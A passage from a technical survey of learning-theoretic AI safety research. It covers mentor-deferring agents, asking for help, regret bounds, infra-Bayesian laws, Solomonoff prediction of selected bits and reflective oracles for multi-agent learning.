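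In the two-button example with a 90/10 prior, an agent with β = 0.95 considers both environments. Each button leads to zero reward in one of them, so every policy's worst-case value is zero, and the agent always defers to the mentor in that case. With β = 0.8, it would consider only environment X and press button A.

The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It samples one environment and one possible mentor policy from its posterior, and defers if that policy's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

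Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, including catastrophes nobody has thought to describe. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy of it in which all rewards are 0 forever once E occurs. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the copy, the agent never causes E for the first time. Only the mentor might.

Until E happens, the true environment μ and its copy μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The chance that the weight of μ ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, so μ_E probably stays among the models the agent considers. As long as it does, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either finds a better policy or asks.

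The dogmatic prior is useful here because the threat of permanent zero reward keeps the agent to what has been done before, while the mentor explores. But the threshold β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, the agent needs β = 0.99999999 to keep the risk at 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weights. The theorem also doesn't distinguish disasters from welcome novelties, and it doesn't protect against an event that has already happened once.

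The agent's class of models must contain the true environment and the copies. Rewards in the true environment must stay above some positive number. Computing the agent's choices is infeasible except for very simple model classes, and the performance guarantees hold only in the limit.

### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy obtains an explicit regret bound by assuming more about the advisor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. The true environment must also be one of N known hypotheses, each consisting of an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a policy for the advisor.

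The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the algorithm has not ruled out. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and learns from the choice. With the two buttons, the agent delegates once, because the advisor would never press each button under the other hypothesis. The agent then learns from the advisor's choice which hypothesis is true.

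Let h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so that h is roughly the number of steps that matter. The regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4). Leaving out constant factors, h = 100 million gives a regret of one million and 100 delegations. But the constant factors are so large that, with ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is vacuous until h exceeds about 46 million, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1 and ignore the loss from recoverable mistakes.

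The advisor can be mediocre. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, an advisor who picks arms at random is enough for the agent to end up close to the best policy. The harder requirement is that the advisor avoid traps in every state, including states that only the agent's plans would bring about. An advisor who acts sensibly in an ordinary office may not do so halfway through building a nuclear reactor that the agent designed. One suggested remedy is for the agent to keep a written record of its reasoning for the advisor to read before taking over, though this assumes that the advisor can understand it.

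### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help, without using Bayesian inference. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for that input. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes it. The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

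They assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. At input x, the payoff of the mentor's action for x′ differs from the payoff of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This isn't enough by itself. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, there are two possible actions, and L = 1. The interval is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin flip determines the right action in each. The wrong action has no chance of causing a catastrophe at the edges of a section and a 1/20,000 chance in the middle. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000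 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It makes around 450,000 mistakes, each with an average 1/40,000 chance of catastrophe, so its chance of survival is about one in 77,000. An agent that asked 10,000 well-placed questions would be safe here, but it would fail in the same way with narrower sections and a longer horizon.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if no input distribution is too concentrated. For inputs with n numerical features, and leaving out logarithms and constants, Plaut and colleagues prove that

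regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The algorithm runs exponential weights over the policies in the class and queries the mentor at random times to update the weights, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever the input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor gave the answer the algorithm now proposes, which limits the loss from each mistake. With one feature and a million rounds, the algorithm makes around 100 mistakes that each add around 0.0001 to its regret, for a total of about 0.01, and it queries the mentor about 100,000 times.

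The exponents get much worse as the number of features grows. With ten features, far fewer than realistic inputs have, the same formulas give a regret of about 0.52 and roughly 720,000 questions, so the agent asks in most rounds and still has a poor guarantee.

In this model, the mentor and the agent face the same sequence of inputs, so the bound doesn't account for damage that the agent's actions do to its later situation. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to MDPs with irreversible actions and no resets. Under local generalization and the usual online-learning assumptions, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. Regret is again measured against the mentor. Kosoy's agent approaches the best policy, but only because its advisor never makes an irreversible mistake.

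The 2025 algorithm has to compute exactly how similar two states are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. His group's experiments with the video game CoinRun support this worry. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of toward the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were no better for deciding when to ask for help than asking at random.

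If nobody is available to ask, the agent may be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can always fall back on a safe action with zero reward. It knows how unfamiliar each state is but not how well its trained policy works there. If the states are i.i.d. and rewards change gradually with unfamiliarity, the agent can achieve sublinear regret by acting only in familiar states at first and slowly including less familiar ones. The two-button example has no safe action and no similar case to learn from.

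### Is low regret the right goal?

Some researchers conclude that regret bounds are the wrong aim for one-time, irreversible decisions. They argue that a learnable class can't contain both X and Y, and that no sensible assumption about the world would exclude either. They would prefer to give the agent a good prior and let it maximise expected utility. They also illustrate how dangerous exploration can be when the stakes are high. In their example, an agent assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would make the world safer by eliminating other dangerous technologies. If the agent used Thompson sampling, it would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it drew a new hypothesis.

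Defenders of regret bounds reply that a better algorithm might first discard the hypotheses under which its cautious starting policy loses value fastest. Here, that would be the hypothesis in favour of war. This is only a conjecture. They mainly argue that Bayes-optimality alone doesn't explain why intelligence works, since a Bayes-optimal agent with a dogmatic prior can do badly forever. If an agent does well in our world only because its prior happens to suit that world, the theory leaves out something important about intelligence.

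The critics answer that evolution could explain the match, since it selected the priors that worked from among many. They accept that we still need to explain why any simple prior works so well. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the rest from simple laws of physics, but a limited agent can't.

One proposed explanation is that our environment is favourable. A single person or small group has rarely been able to cause irreversible damage to everyone, so each generation could explore fairly safely and pass on what it learned. A formal version would require the knowledge gained at each stage to be enough to avoid the traps of the next. Critics object that people dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear weapons by reasoning rather than by trial and error. Defenders reply that governments acted on the chemicals only after some damage was visible, and that no small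 group could have destroyed humanity with them. They don't claim that this kind of luck will continue.

The critics have the better argument about single decisions. In the two-button example, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret flips a coin and ends up in the trap half the time. If the 90/10 prior is well founded, the Bayes-optimal policy ends up in the trap one time in ten. But someone has to supply that prior, and a regret bound is one of the few ways to check that an agent will correct a bad prior when it still can.

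## What if the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses?

A regret bound holds only for environments in the agent's hypothesis class, and the real environment is unlikely to be one of them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the physical world as an MDP would need an astronomical number of states. A class of models that included the exact physics would also be intractable, because the world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it. The agent is also part of the world, so a complete model would have to contain a model of the agent.

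### Success inside the class, failure outside it

An agent that does well throughout a broad class of environments can still do badly outside it, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. Suppose an email assistant gets a reward of 1 on each day it sorts the mail and 0 on other days. It also observes whether the day's first message comes from a customer or a supplier, but this doesn't affect its reward. Its class contains only bandit environments, where the probabilities of each day's observation depend only on that day's action.

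A policy could ignore the mail for as long as the messages alternate between customer and supplier, and sort it every day after the first break in the pattern. If both kinds of message are equally likely, the pattern continues each day with probability 1/2, so the assistant ignores the mail on 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 days on average. In the worst bandit environment, the average is about 2.2 days. The policy therefore has very low regret on the whole class. But if the customer and the supplier always write on alternate days, the assistant never sorts the mail.

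A larger class excludes this policy but not others like it. A POMDP with two hidden states can produce the alternating pattern, so an agent with low regret on all finite-state POMDPs in which it can always get from any state to any other must handle that pattern. But the agent could still ignore the mail when customers write on exactly the days whose numbers are square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1), because every POMDP in the class gives a long stretch of this sequence a tiny probability. Failing only on one random string would be harmless, since the world is unlikely to produce that string, but a simple rule generates the square-free sequence, so the world is more likely to produce it.

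These policies are contrived, and the post's author concedes that training might never produce one. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids them if it knows that its actions don't affect its observations and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. Such an agent never takes an action when another would be better whatever it observes, since switching would raise its expected reward.

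This protection disappears if the agent thinks its actions might affect what it observes. In another of the post's examples, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code: a long run of good observations if the agent chooses the worse action until some later step. The agent complies, but the good observations don't arrive, and a new message follows with an apology and a bigger promise. A prior can give fairly high weight to hypotheses in which such promises are true and very little to any other explanation of the code. The Bayes-optimal agent then keeps complying for a substantial share of its life. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, and the class is learnable, but it doesn't include the true environment, where the promises are false.

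### Predicting a pattern inside arbitrary data

Nobody can model all the mail a person will receive, but a simple rule may still determine which messages are spam. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether Solomonoff induction can find such a rule when the rest of the data follow no computable pattern. In their simplest example, the bits at odd positions are arbitrary, and each bit at an even position repeats the one before it.

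The usual bounds don't show whether Solomonoff's mixture will learn to predict the even bits. If no computable source generates the sequence, the bound on total error doesn't apply. The regret bound does apply, and it compares the mixture with a predictor that gets every even bit right and gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2. But it limits only the total loss, so if the mixture does better than chance on the odd bits, it could do badly on many even bits and still match that predictor overall.

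The answer depends on what the predictor does with the probability that the universal semimeasure M reserves for the sequence ending. Solomonoff's normalised version removes this share, so the probability that bit b follows x is

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version learns every computable sub-pattern. Such a pattern is described by a computable function f that, for every finite string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence and all of them are correct, the probability that the normalised predictor gives to those bits converges to 1. The unnormalised version can fail to converge even on the repeated bits.

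The proof considers the programs whose output breaks the pattern. Since f is computable, one can detect the first break and stop the program there. The total weight of these programs is therefore at most a constant times the chance that a random program prints exactly the output up to that break and halts. This chance becomes negligible compared with the weight of programs that print the true sequence so far and may continue. The last step relies on a theorem that other mathematicians had shared privately but not published.

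Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of that theorem. They analyse the problem as a game between two players who build semimeasures, and obtain the first convergence rates. The sum of the squared errors on the predicted bits is finite, which implies convergence. Their bound on this sum grows like k⁴ × 4^k, where k is the length of the program for the pattern. For a 100-bit program, the second factor alone is about 10^60. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly, whereas it is bounded for a fully computable sequence.

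The rates are better for online classification, where inputs and labels alternate and only the labels follow a rule. If the rule's program runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors is at most of order k³ (log k)⁴, however complicated the inputs are. The sum of unsquared errors can still diverge, even if every label is 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that another form of the mixture, used in reinforcement learning, also keeps this sum bounded.

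All these results require a pattern with no exceptions. If each even bit is an independent draw that is 1 with probability 0.9, nobody knows whether the ordinary normalised predictor converges to 0.9 for every choice of odd bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves convergence for computable random patterns, but only for a version of the predictor that uses reflective oracles. These theorems also cover only prediction, so an agent that expects large future rewards from strange behaviour might still act on false promises like those in the Morse code example.

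### Infra-Bayesianism

Solomonoff's mixture finds partial patterns almost by accident, since each hypothesis gives probabilities for the entire sequence. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, uses hypotheses that can leave most of the world unspecified. Each hypothesis, called a law, gives every action a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the next observation. At each step the environment may use any distribution in the set, and which one it uses may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set and plans for the worst case. Researchers often describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy.

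If M(a) is the credal set for action a, the value of the law M is the highest expected reward per step that an action can guarantee:

V(M) = max over a of min over P in M(a) of E_P[reward].

The regret of a policy π against M over T steps is

max over environments allowed by M of (T × V(M) − expected total reward of π).

Suppose an assistant can send a friendly or a formal payment reminder, and earns a reward of 1 if the customer pays. Under one law, the probability of payment is between 0.4 and 0.8 after a friendly reminder and between 0.3 and 0.7 after a formal one. The law's value is 0.4, because the friendly reminder guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 and the formal one only 0.3. If the true probabilities are 0.45 for friendly reminders and 0.65 for formal ones, an assistant that always sends friendly reminders has no regret against this law, although it could earn 0.2 more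 per reminder on average by sending formal ones.

But several laws can be true at once. Under another law, the probability of payment might be at least 0.6 after a formal reminder and anything at all after a friendly one. This law is also true here, and its value is 0.6. An agent with low regret against both laws must therefore earn at least about 0.6 per reminder. It doesn't need a complete model of its customers to do this, only a true law about how they respond to formal reminders. Appel and Kosoy point out that, in general, such an agent does about as well as the most favourable true law in its class guarantees.

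Updating on observations requires care, because the worst case may depend on outcomes that have already been ruled out. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the agent chooses between actions X and Y only if it lands heads. Murphy chooses between two payoff schemes. In the first, tails pays 1 and X pays 0 after heads. In the second, tails pays 0 and X pays 1 after heads. Y pays 0.4 after heads in both. Before the toss, planning to take X guarantees an average of 0.5, while planning to take Y guarantees only 0.2. If the agent ignores tails once it sees heads, X guarantees 0 and Y guarantees 0.4, so it abandons its plan to take X and takes Y.

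Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by attaching a constant to each possibility to keep track of the expected reward from the eliminated branch. Here the constant is 0.5 for the first possibility and 0 for the second. With these constants, X still guarantees 0.5 and Y still guarantees 0.2. If every credal set contains a single distribution and the agent has an ordinary prior over the laws, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

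### Learning which laws hold

A class of laws is learnable if some policy's average regret goes to zero against every law in the class as the horizon grows. The two-button problem still makes some classes unlearnable, because an ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets each contain one distribution.

An infra-bandit is a law whose credal set depends only on the current action. Every class of infra-bandits with finitely many actions is learnable. The agent can learn without using the list of laws, by choosing the action with the highest average reward so far and trying the others less and less often, but never giving them up entirely. Suppose the true law guarantees a reward of v for some action. Whatever Murphy does, that action's average reward eventually stays above v or only slightly below it. Murphy can make another action look good for a while and then reduce its rewards, but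 the agent switches once that action's average falls below about v. The agent's overall average is therefore at least about v in the long run.

Kosoy proved a more general result for infra-POMDPs, in which a credal set governs the next hidden state. A class of infra-POMDPs is learnable if each one has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does.

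Appel and Kosoy give explicit regret bounds by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to learn which model is true. For an estimate M̄ of the environment's current behaviour, their version is

dec_λ(H, M̄) = min over p of max over M in H of E[V(M) − f(a) − λD²(a)],

where the agent draws action a from p, and f(a) is the expected reward of a under the estimate. D(a) is the Hellinger distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution that M allows. An estimate that agrees with the law therefore counts as accurate even if the law allows many other distributions.

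An accurate estimate in this sense can still be too optimistic. If a law guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm that pays 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the law but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore bound two kinds of error, using an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the market's probabilities violate it. A pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The estimator sets its probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. No bettor can then keep making money, which limits both errors.

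Let β and α be the bounds on total inaccuracy and total optimism, and let dec_ε be the lowest value, over all λ > 0, of max(dec_λ, 0) + λε², for the worst estimate. With ε = √(β/T), the regret is at most

2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ,

where δ is the allowed probability that the error bounds fail. For a million laws and δ = 0.01, β is about 19. Over 10,000 rounds, α is about 470, or 0.047 per round.

These upper bounds are considerably larger than the known lower bounds. If dec_ε is proportional to √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), ignoring estimation errors. Still, the bounds show that regret can grow more slowly than some power of T below 1 if dec_ε shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors are small enough, but not if dec_ε shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

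For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), partly because it relied on weaker assumptions about the size of the rewards. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps, the new bound is lower only after about a billion episodes, ignoring constants. The algorithm is also too slow to use, and whether a fast one can achieve √T regret is an open problem. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the guaranteed value V(M), because regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

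### Predicting a set of labels

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem in which each hypothesis allows a set of labels instead of a set of probability distributions. For instance, Python's grammar allows only certain characters to follow a given piece of code, but it doesn't determine which of them the programmer will type. The learner predicts a set of labels, and its prediction is correct if the set includes the label that occurs and none that the true hypothesis forbids. Without the second requirement, the learner could always be correct by predicting every label.

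In ordinary online learning, either the number of mistakes is bounded or an adversary can force one in every round. Kosoy proves that in this setting, with finitely many labels, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds either is bounded by a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N.

A simple class shows where √N comes from. Suppose there are n inputs, and hypothesis k allows both labels, 0 and 1, at every input except k, where it allows only 1. The adversary shows the first input repeatedly with the label 1. If the learner predicts {0, 1} n times, the adversary can make this input the exception, so all n predictions were wrong. If the learner predicts {1} before then, the adversary makes that prediction wrong by showing the label 0, then moves on to the next input. The learner therefore makes about n mistakes in at most about n² rounds.

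The same three rates occur in a problem called apple tasting, where the learner sees the true label only if it predicts 1. A spam filter faces this problem if its user corrects the messages that reach the inbox but never opens the spam folder. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting class into an ambiguous one with the same best mistake bound. Her theorems still assume that one hypothesis is never violated, and her first attempts to remove this assumption suggest that the standard methods don't work.

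### Experiments with simple agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems whose state doesn't change. One of their tests is a bandit with the same probability intervals as the reminder example. The agent always picks the arm that guarantees 0.4, even if the other arm keeps giving higher rewards, because it has only this one law. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the other arm. This baseline is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the intervals would make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

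Their most informative test has two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary probabilities on which arm pays more but none on whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that chose the action with the highest expected reward:

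| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still about 595. The infra-Bayesian agent thus did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, and when most worlds were safe, its caution made its median regret as high as if it had pulled the worse arm 99 times. One of its laws also described the danger exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would cope with a danger that none of its laws describes.

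A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind the $1 in an open box. The agent left the $1 whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

### When things go better than the law requires

Oddly, comparing with the worst case also means that a policy can have no regret while passing up available reward. Suppose good news earns the assistant 0.8 a day, bad news earns 0, and sorting the mail adds 0.2. Under a law that allows any news, the assistant can guarantee only 0.2 a day. A policy that ignores the mail while good and bad news alternate averages 0.4 a day on the alternating sequence, so it has no regret against this law. Murphy could produce that sequence to make the assistant ignore the mail, but would do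 more harm by sending bad news every day.

More detailed laws can rule out some of these failures. Suppose bad news comes on exactly the square-free days, so about 39% of days bring good news. A policy that ignores the mail earns about 0.31 a day, which is still more than 0.2. But the assistant's class might also contain the law that every day divisible by 4 or 9 brings good news, with no restriction on other days. Those are a third of all days, so under this law an assistant that sorts the mail earns at least about 0.47 a day. The policy of ignoring the mail now has regret of about 0.15 a day, so an agent that learns this class can't follow that policy. A law that captures part of the square-free sequence is enough here, whereas an ordinary agent would need a hypothesis that predicts the sequence.

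If no law accounts for most of the good things that happen to the agent, however, the guarantee becomes very weak. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, these pleasant surprises may be worth more to it than avoiding a burn, so it could touch the stove and still do better than its laws guarantee.

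One proposed fix is to add laws under which the stove burns and the average loss per step from everything else is at most c, for many values of c. Good luck would then support a law with a low c, and the agent would have to avoid the stove to match that law's value. The difficulty is choosing the period to average over. If the period is a fixed number of steps, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck eventually violates every useful law of this kind. If it is the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on the horizon, but the definition of learnability keeps the laws fixed while the horizon grows.

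Letting laws mention the horizon would create new problems. Under one such law, the stove could burn the agent only as many times as half the steps in its life, and would turn things to gold after that. The agent could test this only by spending half its life getting burned.

In the discussion under *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy objected that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, and that every learner has to explore. The post's author replied that this agent had already explored, and that the weather shouldn't cancel what it had learned about stoves. Kosoy then tried a stronger requirement, based on policies that remain optimal when a little noise is added. She found that it fails as stated, because two laws can both be true without any policy being optimal for both.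 She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to stop testing the stove. The criticism therefore applies to the guarantee, but it doesn't show that a sensible algorithm would behave this way.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she set out in 2018 and revised in 2023. The agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which Kosoy considers necessary for building AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend. It starts from AIXI and lists what AIXI lacks. AIXI needs unlimited computation, and it has no regret bound because its hypothesis class includes environments with traps. Even without traps, problems like the 20-choice lock rule out bounds that depend only on the length of the environment's description and how quickly the agent can recover.

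There are also gaps in what AIXI values and how it describes the world. Its rewards depend only on what it observes, but people also care about things they will never see. AIXI also judges a theory by how simply the theory predicts AIXI's observations. Physicists prefer simple equations for particles and fields, but these become extremely complicated when rewritten as predictions of what one observer sees. The agenda also includes finding a way to tell which physical systems are agents and what their goals are.

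For environments outside the agent's class, the agenda also considers extending the results on selected bits, and proving bounds of the form

regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + dT,

where d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis. If d is 0.01, the agent may lose 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps because its models are wrong, in addition to the cost of learning. Appel and Kosoy object that such bounds typically require the nearest hypothesis to be accurate in every state, while realistic approximations are good in some situations and useless in others. A law can simply leave those other situations unrestricted.

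The main unsolved problem for infra-Bayesian agents is to find a class of laws that is rich enough for the real world and small enough to compute with. Kosoy expects one to exist, partly because fairly simple deep learning algorithms work well in many domains. The writer who gave the stove example doubts that theory alone can identify such a class, because nobody has defined which environments count as realistic.

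## How can an agent learn about a world that contains itself and other agents?

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, so they don't include AIXI itself, which no program can implement. Its mixture over these hypotheses belongs to its own hypothesis class, but no program can compute the best action under that mixture. Even a version of AIXI whose actions are only nearly optimal lies outside the class. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the theorem that its predictions converge doesn't apply there.

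Computable agents have a similar problem. If program A runs program B to find out what B will do, and B does the same with A, neither ever finishes.

### The grain of truth problem

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets it if they differ. Suppose they repeat the game forever, each starting with a prior over the other's strategies and always playing the best reply to her updated beliefs.

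In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players can end up playing almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions. The players must repeat the same game, see every move, know their own payoffs, and hold beliefs that don't rule out anything that can happen in the actual play. Their beliefs meet this last condition if each player gives the others' actual strategies some positive weight, however small. This weight is called the grain of truth.

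The reason is the same as for other Bayesian mixtures. If player 1 gives player 2's strategy a weight of 1/1000, Hutter's bound limits her total expected prediction error over the whole game to ln 1000, or about 6.9. Her predictions therefore become accurate, and her best reply to them is nearly a best reply to what player 2 actually does. She may remain wrong about how player 2 would respond to moves she never makes, so the theorem guarantees only that play will resemble that of some approximate equilibrium.

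Player 2's strategy is a best reply to his own beliefs, so the class of strategies has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why one can't just add the missing strategies. Adding player 1's best reply to the list that player 2 considers changes player 2's beliefs, and so may change his best reply to a strategy missing from player 1's list. Adding that strategy changes player 1's best reply, and so on.

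Some small classes of strategies contain the best reply to any beliefs about their own members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate. One such class for this game consists of the strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the class also contains tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply falls outside it.

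John Nachbar showed in 1997 that larger classes face a general obstacle. In games like matching pennies, no class can meet all of these requirements:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class contains simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the random one gives at least some minimum probability.
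- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

They conflict roughly because player 1's nearly best reply has a deterministic version, and swapping heads and tails in that version gives player 2 a strategy that beats it in every round. Player 1 must be able to learn to predict that strategy too, but once she does, she could win every round by playing differently, so her reply wasn't nearly best. This is much like Putnam's diagonal argument, with the opponent in place of the sequence.

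Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related problem in 2001. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to toss a fair coin. But a player who maximises expected reward is willing to do this only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward. If the payoffs are shifted by small random real numbers, an exact tie has probability zero. The players then never randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions.

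### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a way around these obstacles in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an idealised device that answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than a number p. T may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

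This last rule prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. If the oracle answers yes 60% of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the answer should have been no. But if the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, where the rule allows a random answer.

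The oracle also has some freedom with programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle picks a number from 0.3 to 0.5, such as 0.4, and answers as if this were the probability of a 1. This makes every program's output probabilities add up to 1. Another program can find the oracle's number to within one in a million by binary search, using 20 queries.

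The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable. At stage k, the program that approximates it tries candidate answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs named in those questions for k steps to check that they don't contradict the answers. It extends a candidate that passes and backtracks when no extension passes. Each stage has finitely many candidates, and at least one sequence of extensions never fails, so the program eventually stops revising its choice at each stage, although it has no way to detect when this has happened.

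A reflective oracle is weaker than one that can determine which programs halt. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can reliably extract that information from the reflective oracle's answers.

### A class that contains its own best agents

The next step is to list all programs that can toss coins and query the oracle, and to treat each as an environment. A program with access to the oracle can compute a Bayesian mixture over the list, so the mixture is on the list too. An agent that acts optimally under the mixture must also be such a program.

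Suppose there are two actions, α and β, with expected rewards V(α) and V(β) scaled between 0 and 1. A program with the oracle can calculate these values to any chosen precision, but if they are equal, no finite precision will reveal it. Leike and colleagues instead have the agent build a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The agent chooses α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. If V(α) is 0.6 and V(β) is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the agent chooses α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are equally good.

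The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, so its hypothesis class includes environments that contain it. The class also includes every computable environment. This solves the grain of truth problem for agents that share an oracle.

It avoids Nachbar's result by violating the requirement about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list. If one is the 500th program, then in round 500 it makes a move that this opposing strategy never makes. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. How the oracle treats programs that never halt also affects the players' exact expected rewards, and can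 make the rewards for heads and tails equal.

### What the agents converge to

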